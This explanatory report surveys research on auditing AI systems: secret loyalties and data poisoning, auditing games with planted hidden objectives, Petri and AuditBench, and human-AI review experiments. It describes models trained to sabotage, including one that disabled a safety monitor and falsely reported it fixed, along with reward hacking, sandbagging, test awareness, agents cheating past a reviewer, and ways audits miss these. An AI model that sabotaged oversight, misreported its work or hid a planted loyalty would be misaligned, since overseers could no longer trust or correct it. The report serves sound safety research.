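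Specific grading criteria don't reliably stop AI judges from favoring their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this happens because judges prefer text that is familiar to them. Among the most familiar outputs, self-preference was still clear on a coding benchmark but barely visible on a health one. Audit evidence tends to be long, and self-preference also grew with the length of the output, perhaps because long outputs are harder to evaluate.

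### How a secret loyalty could enter a model

An overseer with a secret loyalty could meet most of the other conditions nearly all the time. One loyal to the chief executive might be competent, discreet and honest in every review except the few that affected the chief executive's interests.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes narrow loyalties, where a model takes a specific action in specific circumstances, from broad ones, where the model decides for itself when and how to help. The paper mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior alone doesn't establish a secret loyalty, which requires someone to have built in the preference on purpose.

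Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely source of a loyalty planted in an AI model. Today, planting one in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work, and the people doing it or their colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems take over that work, an executive could order them to plant the loyalty, and no other human would need to know. The resulting models could then pass it on when they help to build their successors. An AI overseer developed through the same process could also inherit it.

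Outsiders can tamper with a model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training, which let users get past the safeguards of its R1 model. That was a simple backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence for the most sophisticated loyalties. A third way to tamper bypasses training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes someone replacing a model that has passed its audit with one that was never audited, and Forethought suspects that companies cannot yet reliably prevent this.

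Lamerton and Roger tested how hard a narrow loyalty is to find. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user already held extreme views that would benefit him. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and at most 2.5% of similar ones that weren't. The audits were black-box, meaning the auditors could only converse with the models or prompt them. When the auditors didn't know who the beneficiary was, their standard techniques never detected the loyalty, even if they knew what triggered it. When they did know, no technique detected it more than 17% of the time on the main models. An automated auditing agent also had trouble telling the loyal models from ordinary ones.

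Forethought had guessed in a January 2026 note that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. The experiment suggests otherwise for narrow loyalties. But the models were small, each technique had only 30 attempts for each combination of model and level of knowledge, and the models showed the loyalty less reliably in unfamiliar conversations. Lamerton and Roger also didn't test methods that look inside the model, which might do better.

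Checking the training data worked better. The experimenters mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had another model rate how concerning 100 random samples from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three samples given the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation.

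This is why access to training records matters so much. An auditor who has only the finished model must guess whom it might serve and in what circumstances. Testing every combination of 100 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each, would take 200,000 conversations. An auditor with the records can look directly for harmful or unexplained data. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code that generated it, the training code and the history of changes to that code, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. The records must also be complete, since an attacker could otherwise leave out the harmful data. Systems for tracking all of a company's training data take time to build, so the company has to start before the threat is serious.

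Separation of duties makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because a chief executive would need accomplices. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and that several people review the code. The company should also compute a digital fingerprint of the model after training and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If the model's fingerprint later no longer matches the copies, someone has altered or swapped the model.

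The same separation should apply to the overseer. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to training could compromise the monitor, and cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. A team that trains the agents and their monitor could compromise both.

### Who checks the checker

If a company uses a second AI system to establish that its overseer meets these conditions, it then needs evidence that the second system meets them too. Adding a third system creates the same problem. The chain must end in an AI system that nobody has checked, or in human reviewers who are too few to check everything. Forethought similarly argues that if a single AI project had a large lead, its audits would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems carrying them out might have secret loyalties themselves.

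In human auditing, too, every auditor needs another to check them. This is manageable partly because auditors are different people with different employers, whereas a thousand copies of one model share its blind spots and any loyalty it has.

Testers can measure an overseer's competence without relying on another overseer if they plant faults themselves, because they then know the answers. If the overseer finds all of 100 planted faults, testers can have 95% confidence that its miss rate on faults of that kind is below 3%. Auditing experiments use this method too. But real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, and the method is weak at detecting a narrow loyalty, because testers would have to plant a fault that the overseer had a reason to hide.

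Human sampling also puts people at the end of the chain, but they read a very small share of the transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from company figures that OpenAI escalated between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions for review, and that people at Anthropic read at most one transcript in a million. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a breach and people read 50 random transcripts a week, they would have a 0.5% chance of seeing a breach in any given week, and would need more than 11 years for a 95% chance of seeing one.

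Random samples are much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. If an overseer wrongly clears 5% of the cases it approves, a person who rechecks 60 randomly chosen approvals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The sample has to come from cases the overseer cleared, because the cases it flagged contain no evidence of what it missed. Major release decisions are rare enough for people to examine every one.

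Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against unintentional errors, because the models make similar ones. It protects better against secret loyalties, since an executive who can tamper with one company's model usually can't tamper with a rival's. Forethought suggests that models from several projects could monitor each other, as long as no project is far ahead of the others. But poisoned public data could still affect models from several developers, and a company would have to let a rival's model read its secrets.

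The remaining reply is that checking can be easier than doing. Finding the skipped test might take a search through thousands of pages, but once an overseer has pointed to the empty folder and the rule, a person can confirm the gap in minutes. That confirmation doesn't depend on the overseer's loyalty or its performance on other tasks. But staff can't check findings they don't understand well enough, and checking doesn't prevent an overseer from reporting only the faults that suit someone. Checking also helps little with an all-clear, because confirming that nothing is missing may require repeating the search. A release panel can therefore act on a confirmed fault from an overseer it barely trusts, but it needs a measured miss rate and good evidence about how the overseer was trained before it relies on an all-clear.

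## Experiments with AI agents that audit other models

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and the auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. The early games used human auditors, but AI agents now play too. Anthropic also uses such agents to audit its models before release.

### How an auditing game works

A typical game has five steps.

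1. One team chooses a fault, such as flattering users or faking solutions to programming problems, and trains a model to have it.
2. The team usually also trains the model not to admit the fault, because a model that confesses when asked would make the game too easy.
3. The team checks that the trained model really does show the fault more often than the original model did.
4. The auditors receive the model, some tools and a limit on time or computing power. In some games they can only converse with the model. In others they can also search its training data or examine its internal activity.
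5. The auditors say what they think the fault is, and someone who knows the answer scores them.

The human baseline comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing what people wanted. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

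Human auditors don't always do so well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues also cite, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

People are also hard to study in this kind of experiment because they can't replay a game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts to produce reliable statistics. An AI agent can start the same game from scratch hundreds of times, so researchers can give it one extra tool and see whether it wins more often.

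### One agent and many

In July 2025, Anthropic published results for three auditing agents, each with a different job. The investigator played the game from Marks and colleagues. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something an auditor can read. In one example, the investigator used these tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

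A single investigator agent won the Marks auditing game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so a wrong first guess often led to a wrong final answer. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Combining runs helps because different runs can start from different guesses. If each run has a 13% chance of finding the fault and the runs are independent, then

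chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it = 1 − 0.87ⁿ

This comes to 43% for four runs, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. Anthropic's 42% is about what four independent runs would achieve if someone could always recognise the right answer among them. If Anthropic combined more than four runs, it lost some of the possible benefit. The runs may have made the same wrong guesses, since copies of one model have correlated errors, or the outer agent may have passed over a correct finding.

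The human teams did better than 42%, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The agent sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing its place in a long investigation. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to its wins, which is more evidence that auditors need the training records.

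The second agent builds evaluations. A researcher names a behaviour, and the agent designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent does red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. It holds hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel, without instructions on what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced, so its use of human time is harder to judge than its success rate.

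### Scenarios, simulations and judges

Anthropic and its collaborators have since released similar tools. One of them, Bloom, released in December 2025, generates tests of a specified behaviour, much as the evaluation agent did. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Bloom's developers validated it on only a small set of models with planted faults.

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI agents to red-team other models. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. For example, the model being tested might be an adviser at an investment firm and find a file showing that it will receive new instructions tomorrow to push clients into risky products. An auditor agent then plays the client or manager, invents the files and simulates the tools. If an approach is unproductive, the agent can rewind the conversation and try another. A separate judge model scores each transcript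 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Using AI agents to audit other models saves a lot of labour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an experiment that originally took more than an afternoon to build and about 15 minutes to recreate with the tool. But Petri depends on people for its ideas, because Anthropic found that the models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and much better at varying one that a person had written.

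In its first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models from three companies each took a turn as the auditor and as the judge, giving 2,775 scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the researchers included.

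The scores also depended on which model acted as judge. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models better scores than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Another judge, o4-mini, was generally lenient. Anthropic tuned the judging instructions for one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.1. It warns that the judge can miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless behaviour, and recommends that researchers check a sample of transcripts by hand.

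### Evidence that an agent fails to use

AuditBench is the largest auditing game among these studies. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 faults, including inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each fault in four versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. The four versions combined two methods of planting the fault with two methods of stopping the model from disclosing it.

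The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 games against each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 games in total. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool. Some tools made the model continue a plain text, write the user's next message or finish an answer that the auditor had begun. In the "assisted" versions, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the tool instead of the auditor.

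| Tool added to ordinary chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

When it could only chat with a model, the agent rarely noticed that the model was favouring Anthropic's researchers. With the assisted version of the second tool, it found this fault in 15 of 16 games against one version of the model and 14 of 16 against another. The tool had made the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs a similar clue about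 whom the model might favour.

But an extra tool often made no difference or did harm. When the agent had the unassisted text-continuation tool, it never used it in two-thirds of games. In games where it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often, and in half of those games it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

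The agent sometimes misidentified a behavior even when the evidence it had described that behavior directly. One model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this, but the agent decided that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

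The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models it audited. Averaged across the tools, the agent won 51.3% of games against the easiest group of models and 22.2% against the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its auditing agent only on easy models would badly overestimate how well it works on harder ones.

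The scoring was generous in that the agent could submit ten guesses and won if any was right. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess to believe, so staff would have to investigate all ten. But the agent was also cheap and had little time. It could write only 25,000 tokens per game, a twentieth of what Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day. A company with plenty of AI labour could use a better model and search for much longer, although the models it needed to audit would probably be more capable too.

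### Audits before a release

These agents already inform decisions about real models. Anthropic used them for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are its published reports on the models' abilities and risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version of Petri in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

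A system card can't show what an audit missed. To study this, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, with a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. When asked in an auditor's scenario to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

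Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the models, based on about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about each of the three saboteurs. The automated audit's overall report and average scores alone exposed only one of them.

The agent had found the evidence against the other two. It almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries and scores for individual conversations, but it lost that information when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. Averages can easily hide such evidence. Suppose a model has 2,100 conversations with an average score of 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour. If ten of those conversations contained open sabotage and scored 10 instead of 2, the average would rise only to about 2.04. The researcher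 caught the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Anthropic could probably fix part of this by changing how the agent writes its report. The game was also harder than a real audit in one way, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. If the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

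The game was easy in other ways. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the sabotage spread to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. Also, only one person played the game, and only once, and coin flips would classify all five models correctly one time in 32. The result is good evidence that this kind of audit can catch a careless saboteur, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a careful one.

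### Planted faults and natural ones

All these success rates are for faults that researchers planted. A company cares about the faults that its own training produces by accident, which could be harder or easier to find.

Faults that arise naturally during training could be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of extra training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small part of the model in ways that some tools can read. A fault that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more diffuse. It may also be one that no researcher has thought to plant, in which case nobody has tested whether the auditors can find it.

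Natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones because researchers make planted faults difficult on purpose. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and a model with a natural fault may not have had such training. The scoring also doesn't count it as a success when an agent finds a real problem that nobody planted, such as one of the quirks Llama 3.3 already had before the experiments.

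AuditBench can't settle which effect is larger, but it shows that the answer matters, because the agent did more than twice as well against one group of models as against another with the same 14 faults. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods produces models closest in difficulty to future ones, so they recommend testing auditors on many kinds of models.

Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to fall into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that such agents can find faults nobody planted, but Anthropic can't calculate the agent's miss rate without knowing how many other unplanned behaviours the model had.

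Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and auditors could make a rough estimate of a model's faults in a similar way. Suppose that two audits of a model find 10 natural faults each, and that 5 of these are the same. The second audit found half of the faults that the first one found, so it probably finds about half of all the faults, which means the model has about 20. The two audits together found 15 of them. This estimate assumes that the audits are independent. If both tend to miss the same faults, their findings will overlap more than those of independent audits, and the true total will be higher than 20. Two copies of one agent would therefore be a bad choice, and it would be better to pair an agent with a human team.

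### Whether the model notices the test

A test may be unrealistic even if the planted fault is realistic, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

To make Petri's scenarios more convincing, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor agent's moves and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand. Together, the two changes led to a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. The filter alone cut it by 37.2%, and the hand-rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had shown awareness in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21% after a 47.3% drop.

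The researchers had worked mainly from cases in which a model said outright that it was being tested. A model could also notice without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence on how much the changes helped with that. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead showed an AI judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would be wrong half the time. With ordinary Petri audits of coding work, it was wrong only 4.6% of the time.

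They then gave the auditor agent real system prompts (the standing instructions a model works under), tool descriptions and code to build its scenarios from. The judge's error rate rose to 32.8%, a large improvement but still well short of half. Some scenarios were still hard to disguise because of their subject. In one, the model learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The judge was wrong about that scenario only 19.3% of the time, even with a rewritten version and the real materials.

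The extra realism made no significant difference to how the tested model behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to fix a program that had an impossible test, without changing the tests, and it cheated about as often in the realistic scenarios as in the others. That is mildly reassuring. The model may cheat at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test, but it is also possible that the realistic versions were still too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in, and leave that question to later work.

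Making tests more realistic can also make them less informative. When Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, some models overlooked them, so those conversations didn't show what the models would have done if they had noticed. Anthropic has since passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an outside organisation, as IT Brief Australia reported. In the current version, the realism filter is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Readers of an audit report based on Petri should therefore ask which settings the auditor used.

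### Two studies of AI researchers

The proposal to use a large AI workforce for oversight depends on AI systems being able to do the work of researchers. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether they can, both using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tested it in a run of about 30 minutes. The agents shared their results and then proposed better methods.

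They received a score for every method, based on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the score measures how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third scores zero. This meant the agents couldn't succeed by training for one test. The researchers also threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

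On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the faults in nearly all the Petri audits. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

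That comparison favors the agents because each person submitted an idea without seeing it run, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. The scores are noisy, so the best of 150 is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

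A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others had tried to get forbidden data or plans past a reviewer. None of the study's reported best methods came from cheating. However, the agents and the model that reviewed the flagged cases were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots.

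In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that people had written but not yet published. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Each agent had to write its own paper, which the people who wrote the original then reviewed as they would a conference submission.

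| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a named fault in a model | Answer an open question and write a paper |
| Feedback during the work | A score for every attempt | Reviews by other AI systems |
| Final judge | Automated tests | Authors who had studied the same question |
| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Both papers rejected |

The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, but they failed on judgement. One agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they had reviewed their own papers and found them not good enough. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

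Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. But the reviews, which Kirgis and colleagues released, describe basic problems that a blind reviewer would probably have noticed too. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the difference probably has more to do with the task than with the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a known fault and a reliable score, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to check. Anthropic adds that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody has checked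 whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Auditing involves both kinds of work. Once an auditor knows what to look for, an agent can build a test for it, run the test thousands of times and perhaps help to reduce the fault. An estimate of millions of AI researchers is most believable for this kind of work. Deciding what to look for and when to stop looking are closer to the task that Kirgis and colleagues set.

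One of the rejected papers contained a mistake that would be serious in an audit. The agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain problem from a model's internal activity, found that none worked and concluded that no such method existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". An auditing agent would make the same leap if it tried a few probes, found nothing and declared a model safe.

The agents in this study made the mistake even though they had AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with a large number of minor ones. The agents gave all the objections similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing their approach. As with the saboteurs, the important evidence was there, but it took a person to see that it mattered more than the rest.

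## Experiments on people who review work and decisions with AI help

Pairing AI agents with people is an obvious remedy when the agents find evidence but misjudge its importance. To test whether the pair catches more than either would alone, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many studies show only that people do better with AI help, which is a much easier test to pass. If the AI alone would have scored higher than the pair, including the person made the result worse, although a company may have other reasons to want a person in charge.

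### An AI critic for code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment of this kind from OpenAI. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. To create known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors then compared critiques by people and models without knowing who had written each one.

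CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred its critiques 63% of the time.

Some reviewers worked with CriticGPT. They received its comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers mostly helped by removing bad comments. CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial things much more often than human reviewers did, and critiques by people working with CriticGPT had fewer of these problems than those it wrote alone.

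McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique at hand, and agreed in 24% of cases that it had a serious fault. Second reviewers without a critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The critic therefore directed people to answers worth rechecking, though most of its reports didn't lead to a serious downgrade. Some of the 24% could also be cases where the reviewer accepted a wrong critique.

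The code samples were short and, unlike today's agents, the critic never had to navigate a large code base. Models have also improved a lot since 2024. The division of labour is still instructive, because people improved the critic's output by removing parts of it and rarely found what it had missed.

### Judges who hear both sides

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either system picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth when an equally able opponent can expose the lie.

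*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two debaters argued over them for three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which was told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

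| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The 21 human judges had passed a training phase. They also had a good sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence after reading a debate, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve the judges' accuracy. When judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations.

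Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Later experiments have had mixed results, especially when the debaters have no hidden text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known technologies. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The debates corrected some mistaken beliefs but left the judges only a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

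Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges read a debate and combined their answers in a weighted vote, which is encouraging for a release panel. But the five experiments with people had only about 100 judgments each, so all of these figures are imprecise.

Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models was less promising. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An older result suggests that the problem will grow. Engels and colleagues compared four tests of oversight, and debate did best of the four at a given gap in ability between the overseen system and its weaker overseer. But success fell in all four tests as the overseen system became stronger, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

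### When the pair does worse than its better half

The broadest evidence on human–AI teams comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured the person, the AI and the team. Many of the experiments tested several arrangements, so there were 370 results. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Vaccaro and colleagues used a standardised difference, *g*:

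*g* = (team's average score − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

On average, teams of a person and an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below), but 0.64 above people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical team would land at about the 41st percentile of what its better member achieves alone, and about the 74th percentile of what people achieve alone.

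| Type of experiment | Team against the better one alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, not clearly above zero |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern in the last two rows. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong about it. If so, a panel member who can't evaluate a pathogen test unaided will also struggle to know when to overrule an AI's opinion of it.

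These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among those from 2022 and 2023 alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

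### Newer experiments

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could give more accurate answers than an AI by questioning it. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on three of every four questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They recorded an answer and a probability, talked with the AI for as long as they liked, and then answered again.

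Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation with the AI to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by simply copying its answers. In 40 conversations, participants got the right answer despite the AI's initial mistake by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what it had told them. However, they lost more accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right than they gained by correcting its mistakes.

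*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

A more successful design lets the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and sends people only the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Raters had to classify each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right on 80.6%.

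The AI answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3% of the time. It therefore made sense to give those 280 to the people, who then had to rate about 15% of the material:

combined accuracy = 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%

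Here 92.4% is the AI's accuracy on the sentences it kept, calculated from the published figures. The combination did better than either the people or the AI alone, and took far less human work than checking everything. But it depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that was confidently wrong about a dangerous capability would keep that case, so nobody would review it.

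### Automation bias

Automation bias causes many of these losses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an unusually clear example, an experiment on radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues.

The researchers asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) into standard categories of cancer risk. Each image came with a suggested category. The researchers had chosen these suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that they came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would learn to trust the tool, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

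| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The participants were professionals doing a task from their daily work, with the image in front of them. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time. Experience did help, probably for the same reason that people did better on the bird task than on the hotel reviews.

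The difference between the columns overstates the harm that wrong suggestions did, because part of it comes from the help that correct ones gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, found that 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The radiologists also had no patient at risk, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

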